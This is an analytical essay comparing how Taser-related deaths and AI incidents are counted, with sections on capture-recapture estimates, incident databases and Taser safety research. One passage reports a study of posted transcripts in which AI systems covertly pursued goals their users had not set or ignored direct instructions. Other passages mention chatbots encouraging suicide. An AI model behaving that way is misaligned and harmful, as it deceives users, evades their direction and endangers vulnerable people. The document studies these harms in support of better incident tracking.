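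The manufacturer's count was 24. It accepted only deaths from secondary injuries, such as a fall or a fire that the Taser had caused. This was already a retreat from 2004, when Rick Smith said that the weapon had never caused a death. (The company also keeps its own database of deaths in custody, which it declined to share with Reuters.)

Steve Tuttle, a company vice president, objected that the Reuters total exaggerated the danger because most of the deaths also involved other kinds of force, according to Police1's *Report questions role of TASERs in police-related deaths*. The lawsuits in Reuters's own data support his claim about other force, since only 120 of the 442 wrongful death suits alleged that police used no force except the Taser. But a death that involved both a Taser and a chokehold is equally weak evidence for or against the Taser.

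The company's own rule is more seriously flawed because it counts a death from a broken neck but not one from a stopped heart, whatever the medical examiner decided. Officials attributed 153 deaths at least partly to the Taser and the company counted only 24, so it rejected at least 129 of the officials' rulings. Some of those rulings may well be wrong, and the company could cite what it said were more than 700 reports on the weapon's safety. But the figure of 24 is not evidence that the current is harmless to the heart, because the company assumed this when it chose which deaths to count.

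### The Associated Press

The Associated Press's 2024 total of 1,036 is close to Reuters's, but it covers deaths from 2012 to 2021 after police used any force beyond handcuffs, apart from guns and car chases (Stevens, Pritchard and Wieffering, *This is how reporters documented 1,000 deaths after police force*). Many of these people died after officers held them face down. The Reuters count is better compared with 538, the figure for encounters involving Tasers in *In Hundreds of Deadly Police Encounters, Officers Broke Multiple Safety Guidelines* (Seewer, Dunklin and Stevens, 2024).

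AP required stronger proof than any of the other counts. It relied on primary documents, usually government records, and excluded about 100 suspected cases that were supported only by news reports or a lawsuit's allegations. AP also left out deaths that involved only jailers, prison guards or federal agents. It counted suicides only when officers had used significant force, for example by shocking someone to stop them cutting themselves. The man with the slashed wrists might have met that test, but he died before the period AP covered.

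AP set no short time limit. It counted a 79-year-old veteran with dementia who fell and broke his hip when police shocked him in a Minnesota nursing home, and who died of complications two months later. A rule that covered only deaths within a day of the shock would exclude him, although the link between the Taser and his death is clearer than in most cases on any of the lists.

AP demanded better proof than Amnesty but still found more deaths, an average of 54 a year (538 in total), compared with at least 21 that Amnesty knew of in 2016. This rough comparison suggests that limited searching leaves out more cases than a high standard of proof does. AP's reporters spent three years on the project and filed roughly 7,000 records requests, but they could document only one death in Philadelphia, a city of 1.6 million people, the same number as in Philadelphia, Mississippi, which has a population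 of 7,000.

| Count | Place and period | Which deaths it includes | Total | What officials ruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arizona Republic* (Anglen) | US and Canada, September 1999 to January 2006 | Any after a police Taser strike | 167 | Taser a cause, a contributor or not ruled out in 27 |
| Amnesty International, 2008 | US, from 2001 | Any reported after a police Taser strike | Over 330 | Taser a cause or contributor in over 40 |
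| Amnesty International, 2016 | US, from 2001 | Deaths after police used electric-shock weapons | At least 700 | No figure |
| Reuters | US, 1983 to July 2017 | Named person, confirmed Taser use, few gunshot cases | 1,005 | Taser a cause or contributor in 153 of 712 rulings |
| Manufacturer | As of 2017 | Secondary injuries only | 24 | Not part of the rule |
| Associated Press (Stevens and colleagues) | US, 2012 to 2021 | Any less-lethal police force, proved by documents | 1,036, with Tasers in 538 | Police caused or contributed to about half |

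The last entry in the table is not comparable with Reuters's 21%, because it covers every kind of police force.

### What AI databases count

AI incident databases face the same choices. AI incidents still had no consensus definition in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three public collections show the range of approaches: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. AIAAIC's definition, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, begins with "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and covers events that cause or could cause harm.

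| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an allegation enough? | Yes | No by definition, but the monitor relies on news reports that the OECD does not verify | The definition doesn't say |
| Do near misses count? | Yes, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Not as incidents; the OECD calls them "hazards" | Yes, if the event could have caused harm |
| Does indirect harm count? | Yes, if the AI made a real difference | Yes, explicitly | The definition doesn't say |

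The AI Incident Database has the most detailed rules. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If so, the event is not an incident. The AI need not be the only or main cause. Editors don't investigate whether the allegation is true, but write "reportedly" or "allegedly" in the incident's title.

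For near misses, editors look at what prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that counts. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard worked. This keeps the list from filling up with cases where safeguards succeeded, but it also discards evidence of how often they are needed.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system that draws on a service processing more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and everything else. When articles about the same event point to different categories, the monitor uses the most common one. If two articles describe a risk and a third describes an injury, the monitor records a hazard, even if the third article's reporter was the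 only one to find the victim.

The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. This is a serious limitation for disputed deaths because autopsy findings and lawsuits can take months, so the best evidence about a death might be recorded under a separate event.

The man whose sister found his last conversation with a chatbot will appear in none of the three collections if she tells only the company, because they all depend on public information. If a newspaper reports her account, the AI Incident Database can record it as an allegation, provided his death probably would not have happened the same way without the chatbot's replies. For the OECD to include the case, its language models would have to classify the article as describing a death that the chatbot directly or indirectly led to. AIAAIC would need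 a "sudden" event, which describes his death but not the months of conversation before it.

Reuters and AP required strong evidence that police had used force, but not that the force had caused the death. The AI databases do roughly the reverse, accepting unproven accounts of what happened but applying a test of whether the AI made a difference. There is a good reason for the difference. Few people ever receive a Taser shock, so a death soon afterwards deserves attention whatever the cause. But so many people use chatbots that a list of everyone who died after using one would consist almost entirely of unrelated deaths. A database of AI harm therefore needs some test of cause when deciding which cases to include, even though cause is the hardest question to settle.

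### One incident or a million

Each Taser death can be listed by the person's name and the date, but AI incidents often have no such obvious unit to count. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents from their own collection and described the kinds that editors found hardest to handle.

Some AI harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm stopped, because many of the children went into foster care. Counting each family as a separate incident, rather than the whole scandal as one, would make the database's total much larger.

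Other harms are visible only in aggregate. The database has an entry for a report that YouTube recommended election fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues count this as a possible harm to society, but they can't say whether any individual viewer was harmed. The equivalent for Tasers would be a small rise in deaths across a city, with no way to tell which of the dead would otherwise have survived.

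The most awkward problem in counting chatbot incidents is that the same fault can recur in many conversations. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about mixing two medicines in one of every 10,000 conversations, or 100 times in a million. Ten people follow the advice and fall ill, and newspapers report on three of them. A chart of "AI incidents" could reasonably count one fault, 100 bad answers, ten injuries or three news stories.

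Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the 90 answers that nobody followed would usually not count. The three reported illnesses could count as three separate incidents or as "variants", the database's term for distinct events with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. The seven unreported illnesses would not appear. If a researcher published the error rate without identifying anyone who fell ill, editors would file it as an "issue", their category for a risk without a specific harmful event. A fault that hurt ten people could therefore add three incidents to the total or none.

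Sidhu and colleagues list the choice between counting one incident and counting many as an open problem. A fairly simple practical answer is to count both, because an engineer needs one record of the fault to fix the model, and an official needs the number of people affected to know how much harm it did. Atherton and McGregor already allow something similar for coordinated campaigns, such as a disinformation operation. Editors can create one record for the campaign and linked records for events within it that have their own date, victim or consequences. Atherton and McGregor warn against making a record for every post, which would inflate the total without adding information. The same structure would suit a faulty model, but only the company could supply most of the numbers.

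### Broad lists and graded evidence

Some evidence supports Tuttle's complaint that a broad count misleads people. In February 2018, Euronews (2018) reported an updated Reuters total of 1,028 cases and described them as "deaths caused by being shocked by a Taser". Reuters had not claimed this, and officials were known to have blamed the weapon, at least partly, in fewer than one in six of the cases. A careful definition in a methodology note does little to prevent other outlets from misdescribing the count.

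But the narrow count is more misleading than the broad one. Readers can start with the Reuters list, set aside the deaths without rulings and those that officials blamed only on drugs or heart disease, and arrive at 153, but they can't recover the deaths left out of the company's 24. If researchers later conclude that shocks to the chest are more dangerous than they thought, they can re-examine the heart deaths on the Reuters list, whereas the company's list will contain none.

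It is better to record cases broadly and grade each one by the strength of its evidence. *The Arizona Republic* came close to this in March 2005, when it reported separately how many examiners had called the Taser a cause, how many a contributing factor, and how many could not rule it out. Its later figure of 27 combined the three groups, which made the list harder to use. A graded record for chatbots might separate deaths where a court or coroner found that the chatbot contributed, deaths where a published conversation shows it encouraging suicide, and deaths where the family's allegation is the only evidence. Anyone quoting a total would then have to say which grades it included, or at least critics could easily check.

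Annotators using one of the AI Incident Database's classification schemes mark each finding as "known" or "potential" and record the supporting text and their reasons, so that later editors can revise the grade. By 2024 the scheme covered only 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents, according to Paeth and colleagues. The grades also apply to explanations of why a system failed technically, not to whether the system caused the harm. Grading takes time, and annotators disagree. Refining the definitions and examples in another of the database's schemes reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it.

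Grades also need to distinguish between a finding that clears a product and a finding that doesn't mention it. Reuters obtained 559 rulings that did not name the Taser. In some, the examiner had considered the shock and rejected it, but in others the examiner may never have addressed it. Dunklin (2024) reports in *Key Findings From AP's Investigation Into Police Force* that in many of AP's cases, significant police force went unmentioned and officials blamed drugs or existing health problems instead. Similarly, a coroner who has never seen a dead person's chatbot conversations will not mention them, and a database should not record the omission as a finding that the chatbot played no part.

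## How many cases the records miss

Stevens and colleagues call the Associated Press's total "undoubtedly an undercount", but they don't estimate how many deaths it missed. Doing so would take a second list of the same events, because the overlap between two incomplete lists indicates how much each one misses. This method, *capture–recapture*, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she catches 80 fish, and 20 of them have marks. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish, so the lake holds about 400.

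In general, if one list holds n1 cases, another holds n2, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

### Police killings in 2015

Feldman and colleagues used this method to estimate how many people US police killed in 2015. One list was *The Guardian*'s The Counted, which the newspaper built almost entirely from local news reports. The other was the set of death certificates coded as "legal intervention", the official category for deaths at police hands. The newspaper's definition was broader, so they removed 60 of its 1,146 deaths, such as killings by officers in domestic disputes. That left 1,086 deaths on the newspaper's list and 523 on the official one, with 487 on both:

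1,086 × 523 / 487 ≈ 1,166

| | Certificate coded as legal intervention | Not coded as legal intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On *The Guardian*'s list | 487 | 599 | 1,086 |
| Not on *The Guardian*'s list | 36 | 44 (estimated) | 80 |
| Total | 523 | 643 | 1,166 |

The newspaper found 487 of the 523 official cases, or 93%. If it also found 93% of all the deaths, its 1,086 cases imply a true total of about 1,166. The official category would then have held only 45% of the deaths, and about 44 deaths would appear on neither list.

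The overlap of 487 is partly an estimate. The public file of death certificates contains no names, so Feldman and colleagues submitted the newspaper's names and birth years to a restricted government index of deaths. They matched 991 of the 1,086 people, and 444 of those had the legal intervention code. They assumed that the other 95 had the code at the same rate, which added 43. If none of the 95 had it, the overlap would be 444 and the formula would give about 1,279 deaths. That is unlikely, because the matched and unmatched people were similar in most respects, but it shows that missed matches inflate the estimate. Wrongly pairing records of two different people would lower it.

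### When both lists miss the same deaths

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a death on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. Feldman and colleagues question this because journalists and death investigators both often rely on the police for information. If a police force issues no press release and withholds documents from the coroner, the death may be missing from both lists.

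Suppose police kill 1,000 people, and half of the deaths are widely publicised while the other half get almost no publicity. Two lists each catch 80% of the publicised deaths and 20% of the others. Each list has 500 names, 340 names are on both, and the formula gives an estimated total of 735. Together the lists name 660 people, so a researcher would conclude that 75 deaths were missing when the true number was 340. Nearly all of the overlap comes from the publicised deaths, which makes both lists look more complete than they are.

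To test how much dependence between the lists could matter, Feldman and colleagues used measurements of dependence from studies of killings in five other countries. They assumed that the American lists were as dependent as those from Syria, which had the highest value. This multiplied the estimated number of deaths missing from both lists by about two and a half, to 111, but raised the estimated total only to 1,233, because the newspaper had found nearly all the official cases. The true total could be higher if the American lists were more dependent than the Syrian ones, which can't be checked with only two lists.

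The assumption that the lists are independent matters far more when they overlap less. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had earlier compared two law enforcement datasets, each of which caught roughly half the deaths. The bureau estimated an average of 928 deaths a year between 2003 and 2011, or about 1,200 after adjusting for agencies that never reported. Using the same data, the statisticians Kristian Lum and Patrick Ball allowed for dependence between the lists and estimated 1,500 a year, before adjusting for those agencies.

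### What the estimate shows about Tasers

Firearms account for 93% of the deaths on *The Guardian*'s list, so the estimate of 1,166 deaths is mainly about shootings. Feldman and colleagues could not tell how the 36 people missing from the newspaper's list had died, so a separate estimate for Tasers is not possible. Such an estimate would also be sensitive to small changes in the count, because only six of the 46 Taser deaths they matched to certificates had the legal intervention code. If the newspaper had missed no Taser deaths with that code, the formula would give a total of 46, but if it had missed two, the total would be 61.

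The newspaper's 93% coverage probably doesn't hold for Taser deaths. Stevens and colleagues found that about 270 of AP's 1,036 deaths, roughly a quarter, were in none of three well-known public databases that include non-shooting deaths. Some of the 270 may not have met those databases' definitions, since AP included deaths whether or not police force had caused them. But officers' reports often used vague phrases such as "taken into custody" to describe serious force, and a reporter who relied on such a description might never learn that officers had used a Taser.

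The death certificates are worse, with only 13% of the 46 Taser deaths coded as legal intervention, compared with 47% of the 920 firearm deaths. The miscoded shootings are also easier to find, because nearly all of them were coded as "assault", while the other 40 Taser deaths were spread across five categories.

This comparison assumes that the Taser helped cause the deaths. Feldman and colleagues included most other deaths in custody only if the newspaper described how police might have caused them, but Taser use was enough for them to include a death.

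One way to meet the objection is to count only the deaths coded as the result of another person's act, presumably the officer's. This excludes deaths coded as accidents, because that category includes drug overdoses. It leaves 16 Taser deaths, six coded as legal intervention and ten as assault. So 38% of these Taser deaths were correctly coded as legal intervention, compared with 49% of the shootings. With only 16 Taser deaths, that difference could easily be due to chance.

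So most of the gap between 13% and 47% may reflect disagreement about what killed people, rather than worse coding of Taser deaths. But even on the narrower test, the official category missed more than half of the deaths for both weapons, so using it to count Taser deaths would still give a figure that was far too low.

Multiplying the official figure by a national correction factor would not solve the problem, because the share of deaths miscoded varied so much from place to place. Among states with at least ten matched deaths, it ranged from 18% in Washington to 100% in Oklahoma. The share was 38% in the richest fifth of counties and around 60% in the rest. Whether a medical examiner or a coroner certified the death made no clear difference.

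### Official counts since 2015

A later study, *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), compared death certificates with three open databases, including The Counted, and used the differences to adjust the official figures. This method should work well for shootings but probably captures a smaller share of Taser deaths, because many of AP's cases were missing from public databases.

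The government has also adopted the journalists' method. In mid-2015 the Bureau of Justice Statistics redesigned its count of arrest-related deaths to start with a search of news reports and then ask police, medical examiners and coroners for details. Feldman and colleagues suggested going further by making these deaths notifiable, as some infectious diseases are, and cited a new Tennessee law as a chance to test the idea. But in 2024 Stevens and colleagues found that the national number of non-shooting deaths was still unknown because of poor implementation and inconsistent police reporting. Participation in the FBI's voluntary collection was also still too low for it to release incident data.

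### Why two AI databases are not enough

To make the same estimate for AI incidents, a researcher would need two lists that cover the same kind of event in enough detail to match individual cases. The lists would also need to draw on sources that miss different incidents. The main public AI databases don't meet this last requirement because they rely mostly on news reports.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise that AI was involved, and a record has to survive. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. Two databases built from news reports share the first four filters, so if a family never learns that an algorithm rejected their benefits claim, the case will be missing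 from both, however careful the editors are.

Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. The number of incidents they share would therefore mainly show how well they cover the news. Capture–recapture would estimate how many incidents reach the press and underestimate how many happen. The AI Incident Database also depends on a small group of readers to submit incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of its incidents.

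Matching is difficult too, because many AI incidents have no named victim or exact date. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 9,001 incidents. They used language models to judge whether similar records described the same event, and told the models to keep records apart when unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". That is sensible for a catalogue, but in capture–recapture each missed merge reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. Shared news sources bias the estimate downwards, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

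Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, removed duplicates and were left with 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) kept duplicates in its 9,705 entries from the same three databases. Neither total is enough to estimate how many cases the records miss, because the formula needs the number of duplicates.

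In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools) and found 115 duplicates among 602 candidates. But they conclude that the duplicates cannot show how many events nobody disclosed, because the sources overlapped and were not random samples.

### A test with a known answer

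The true number of AI incidents is unknown, so nobody can check an estimate of it. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture–recapture on a smaller problem where the true count was known. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents and counted every action in a separate ledger. Two activity logs also recorded the actions but lost some whenever Theodoro shut down the software that relayed them. A third record showed only the final state of the system, such as which files had changed.

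With all three records, the 95% interval (a range meant to contain the true number 95% of the time) contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. With only the two activity logs, which had outages at the same time, it did so in 10. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate with all three records from 97% to 90%, but adding a record with a different weakness still made a large difference. Two news databases resemble the two activity logs.

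Theodoro also simulated other kinds of loss. Matching records by what they described instead of by an exact identifier cut the success rate from 95% to 40%. In another simulation, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the final-state record couldn't show, and the success rate fell to 19%, yet the intervals were barely wider than before. An estimate from AI incident databases could look precise and be just as misleading.

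### Lists from other sources

Self-driving cars are the most promising case for a proper estimate, because a crash has a date, a place and a vehicle, and companies must report many crashes to regulators. A researcher could try to match those reports with the crashes in a news-based database. The dates might not agree, because databases typically record an AI incident by the date of the report, which can be days to months after the event, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that several federal crash reports may describe the same incident, so the researcher would also have to remove duplicates before matching.

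For most other AI systems, the best second list would be the companies' own records. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had revealed the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues suspect that many problems companies find and fix themselves never reach the database.

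Combining company records with news reports could make the estimate too high if the incidents that companies record are less likely than others to appear in the press. Companies' filings to investors are no substitute. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

Social media can reveal incidents that newspapers ignore. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations and commands that people had posted on X. They looked for AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users had not set, or showing related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions, and found 698 incidents in six months. They argue that news-based databases tend to miss such incidents because the incidents are technical and rarely kill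 anyone. Their list depends on users noticing the behaviour and posting about it, so it misses different cases from a news-based database, as a second list should. Someone would still have to compile another list of the same behaviour to match it against.

For deaths like that of the man whose sister found his last conversation with a chatbot, the natural records to compare would be coroners' files and the complaints that chatbot companies receive. Names and dates would make cases easy to match, but a list drawn from coroners' files would include only the deaths where someone had thought to check the conversations.

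### How large the gap might be

Mengesha and colleagues had no suitable lists for chatbots and self-harm, so they used another method to estimate how many conversations US users had in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published figures on how often its models responded badly in such conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied these rates to all US chatbot users and arrived at about 4 million conversations.

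A search of the AI Incident Database for the same year found 12 matching entries. Six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were general stories covering many users. A search of the OECD's monitor found three cases, after removing duplicates and general stories. If all three were also among the database's six, capture–recapture would estimate a total of six, which would suggest that the two sources together had missed no cases.

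The figure of 4 million is rough and probably too high. OpenAI measured bad responses in conversations it described as challenging, and the calculation assumes other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. Even if the estimate were 100 times too high, there would still have been 40,000 such conversations. Most of them presumably did not end in injury or death, so the comparison shows how seldom a dangerous reply becomes a recorded incident, but not how many deaths the databases missed.

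## What tests before sale could and could not show

When the record of harm is incomplete, people often rely on tests done before the product was sold. The makers of the Taser could always cite such tests, which gave fairly good evidence that a short shock rarely harms a healthy person, but much less evidence about its effects on the people police actually shock. AI companies now face a similar problem with the evaluations they run before releasing a chatbot.

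### How a shock might kill

A shock could kill by changing the heart's rhythm. Heart muscle contracts when an electrical pulse reaches it, so current from a dart near the heart can set the heartbeat, as a pacemaker does. Cardiologists call this *capture*. The X26, the model most studies used, delivers about 1,140 pulses a minute. A heart that responds to every third pulse beats 380 times a minute, too fast to pump much blood. If it speeds up further, it can go into ventricular fibrillation, which is fatal unless someone restores a normal heartbeat.

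Most of the evidence comes from pigs. *TASER Electronic Control Devices Can Cause Cardiac Arrest in Humans*, by the cardiologist Zipes (2014), describes an experiment in which 52 of 53 shocks to the chest took over the heart's rhythm, while none of 56 shocks elsewhere did. When the researchers gave the pigs adrenaline to imitate the stress of an arrest, one of 16 shocks led to fibrillation. In another experiment, ten-second shocks across the heart caused fibrillation in two of four pigs.

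Pigs' hearts fibrillate more easily than human hearts, so we can't use these results to estimate how often a person would die. But capture does happen in people. One man's pacemaker recorded a very fast heartbeat during each of two shocks, and a volunteer's heart reached 240 beats a minute during a test of a new Taser. Neither person had symptoms or went into fibrillation.

Shocks could also kill by making the blood acidic enough to stop the heart, because muscles release acid when they contract hard for a long time. In pigs, two 40-second shocks lowered the blood's pH from a normal level of about 7.4 to 6.86. A drug that paralysed the muscles prevented the drop, so the contractions caused it, not the current itself.

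TASER International argues that struggling adds more acid to the blood than a Taser shock does. Its 2009 training bulletin, *New Medical Research Disproves the Acidosis Theory of Liability*, cites studies in which shocks of up to 15 seconds added little acid, even in exhausted volunteers, while 45 seconds of punching a heavy bag could produce dangerous levels. If so, a Taser that ends a fight quickly may make the person shocked safer. The studies don't cover someone who fights, receives several long shocks and keeps fighting.

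The bulletin also cites research on pigs shocked for up to 30 minutes, which found no higher mortality with longer shocks. This appears to be Penn State's *Study on the Effects of Continuous Application of the Taser X26* (2007), in which three of ten pigs died, two of them after about four minutes. The bulletin's summary does not mention the deaths, though police rarely shock anyone for that long.

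Falls, like the one Jerry Pickens suffered, are the least disputed way that Tasers cause harm. The bulletin calls them the main risk of serious injury or death.

### The first safety tests

Theodore Bernstein, an electrical engineer at the University of Wisconsin, relied mostly on calculation in his 1976 review for the Consumer Product Safety Commission and did not test the weapon on people. He converted measurements of its pulses into an equivalent steady current. He assumed that the heart responds equally to all frequencies up to 13 kHz and not at all to higher ones. The result was about 10 milliamps, roughly a tenth of the level thought to cause fibrillation.

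Bernstein concluded that the output was not lethal, but added that some people might be susceptible and that stronger or more frequent pulses would increase the hazard. Of the later models, the M26 was far more powerful, and the X26 delivered about 19 pulses a second instead of 13.

The Commission's medical office agreed that the weapon would not kill a healthy adult when used as directed. But it warned that the margin of safety was smaller for people with heart disease and during prolonged shocks, and that children and the elderly were more vulnerable. The government therefore had the main objections to later Taser research on file by 1976.

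The company's own tests before sale were small. In late 1995 it approached Stratbucker, a consultant in Omaha, who set out to establish a margin of safety for the Air Taser by raising its output well above normal and observing the effects (Stratbucker, 1996). Berenson reported that the main safety studies behind the M26 used one pig in 1996 and five dogs in 1999. The researchers gave the dogs drugs, including adrenaline, and applied 17,000 pulses over two days. Even with that many pulses, a test on five dogs could easily miss a rare susceptibility. If one dog in 20 had been susceptible, there would have been a 77% chance that none of the five was.

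In a safety document for police, TASER International (2000) reported that it had tried various electrode placements on an animal and found no adverse effects on the heart. It also said the M26 was well within international electrical safety limits. Neither statement addressed how the weapon would affect someone with heart disease who had taken cocaine.

### Healthy volunteers

Most of the human studies came after police were already using the weapons. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure*, the 2021 systematic review in *JAMA Network Open*, found 33 that met its criteria, and they have a lot in common:

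| Feature | Studies, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Included law enforcement officers as participants | 27 |
| Fewer than 30 participants | 19 |
| Longest shock was 15 seconds or less | 30 |
| At least partly funded by the manufacturer | 17 |
| Higher risk of bias | 22 |

The studies generally found small, temporary changes in heart rate, blood pressure or blood chemistry. One Air Force study of 24 people reported changes in heart tracings that suggested a risk of a dangerously fast rhythm. The most serious result came from a company-funded test of a prototype on 45 people, in which one volunteer's heart reached 240 beats a minute. The company did not release that version, and a modified one caused no significant effects. Volunteer studies can therefore catch a problem, although the researchers noticed this one only because they were watching the heart with ultrasound.

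Even if the volunteers had resembled the people police arrest, there were too few of them to reveal a rare risk. The 33 samples add up to about 1,130 people, some of whom may have been in more than one study or never shocked. By a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence, when nobody in a group of *n* people suffers an event, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is about 1 in 375. A lawyer for the company put the risk of cardiac arrest at around 1 in 100,000, according to Zipes. Ruling out a higher risk than that would take about 300,000 volunteers.

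The test conditions also made harm less likely. Researchers often attached clips instead of firing darts into the skin. In one study, drunk volunteers lay on their backs, so they could not fall, and the electrodes were on the right side of the body, away from most of the heart. Another study excluded a man with coronary artery disease and an irregular heartbeat. Excluding him was ethical, but the risk to people like him remained unknown.

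Even when Kunz and colleagues gave volunteers unusually long shocks, they placed the darts on the lower body and provided a button to stop the current after 20 seconds. Half of the volunteers stopped early, which someone under arrest cannot do.

Monitoring the heart during a shock is difficult because the weapon's current interferes with the equipment. *Respiratory and Cardiovascular Response during Electronic Control Device Exposure* reports a study of 23 police trainees. The sensor lost its signal for about two seconds when the current started and for another two when it stopped. The researchers saw no disruption to the heart, but the shock lasted only five seconds.

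In 2011 the National Institute of Justice's *Study of Deaths Following Electro Muscular Disruption* found no conclusive medical evidence that short shocks pose a high risk to healthy people who are neither stressed nor intoxicated. It put the risk of death below 0.25%, which would still allow nearly 250 deaths in 100,000 uses. The institute's summary of the same project, *NIJ In-Custody Death Study*, notes that many of the deaths followed repeated or continuous shocks, whose risks were unknown.

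The 2021 review also rated the risk as low under the conditions tested, but described those conditions as probably unrepresentative of real police encounters. The research supported the claim that a short shock is unlikely to harm a rested, sober, healthy adult, but not the claim that the weapon is safe for someone who is ill, drugged, exhausted, held down or shocked repeatedly.

### Does the funding matter?

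*Funding source and author affiliation in TASER research* (Azadani, Tseng and colleagues, 2011) compared 50 human and animal studies. Reviewers who did not know the purpose of the comparison judged whether each study had concluded that Tasers were probably safe. They found that 22 of the 23 studies with company funding or authors (96%) had reached that conclusion, compared with 15 of the other 27 (56%). Azadani and colleagues describe the company-linked studies as "nearly 18 times more likely" to do so, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The ratio of probabilities is about 1.7.

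The 2021 review found no such clear difference, perhaps because it left out animal studies. Azadani and colleagues point out that some company-funded researchers shocked healthy people in the back, while some independent researchers shocked pigs close to the heart. Each design made a particular answer more likely without anyone falsifying a result. Funding may therefore have affected which questions researchers asked more than how honestly they answered them. Companies may also have left unfavourable studies unpublished.

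### The 2009 advice on chest shots

Until September 2009, Taser taught officers to aim at the centre of the body. That month it issued a bulletin telling them to aim lower and avoid the chest when possible. The Associated Press reported in *Taser issues advisory on use of stun guns* (2009) that this was the first time the company had suggested any risk of cardiac arrest.

In the bulletin, the company said that lower shots were more effective, avoided a "controversy" about the heart and increased the safety margin against a "remote potential risk of cardiac effect". It cited research showing that the distance between dart and heart was the main factor. Three days after the advice became public, TASER International's *TASER Training Bulletin 15.0 Regarding Medical Research Update and Revised Warnings* (2009), a memo to police forces, said the change had "less to do with safety and more to do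 with effective risk management". Rick Smith also denied that the company now saw a greater cardiac risk, according to Police Magazine's *TASER CEO Clarifies Chest Shot Guideline* (2009).

Lawsuits clearly influenced the decision. The bulletin's title refers to a case in which a jury found the Taser 15% responsible for a man's death, and the memo explains how lower shots would help police defend themselves in court. But the reasons are compatible, since a risk the company considered remote could still be expensive if a jury took it seriously.

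The company could have given the advice earlier. In 2013, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the death of a teenager shocked in the chest in North Carolina. It found that the company had known of studies linking the X26 to a risk of fibrillation and had failed to warn users. The company had funded two of the studies that found capture, according to the South Carolina Law Review's *Fontenot (Turner) v. TASER International*.

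Another appeals court ruled two to one for the company in a case about a weapon sold in August 2006. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Stunning Result Sixth Circuit Finds No Duty to Warn for Taser* explains that, under the majority's ruling, the company had a duty to warn only if it knew, or had reason to know, of the particular risk in the case, and that general knowledge of a risk was not enough.

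### Zipes's cases and the replies

*Sudden cardiac arrest and death following application of shocks* (Zipes, 2012), published in the American Heart Association's journal *Circulation*, describes eight people aged 16 to 48 who lost consciousness after an X26 shock with at least one dart in the front of the chest. Seven died, and the eighth survived with memory problems. Two teenagers had received only one five-second shock.

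Zipes argued that the shocks had caused fibrillation. Some of the eight may have had heart disease, and several had been drinking, but he thought neither was likely to have stopped the heart at the exact moment of the shock. He suggested that heart disease and alcohol made fibrillation easier to trigger. His argument is reasonable, but he underestimated other stresses present at the same moment. An officer usually fires a Taser during a chase or a struggle, which could also set off a fatal rhythm in a diseased heart.

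Zipes disclosed a conflict of interest. He had studied the cases as part of lawsuits and had been a paid expert witness for people suing over such deaths. Cases that reach a cardiologist through lawyers are likely to be the ones where the Taser looks most responsible, so they can't show how common such deaths are.

EMF-Portal, a database of research on electromagnetic fields, lists four letters in reply. Zipes says that doctors with ties to the company wrote three of them, and that they disputed details of individual cases without denying that a Taser could cause fibrillation.

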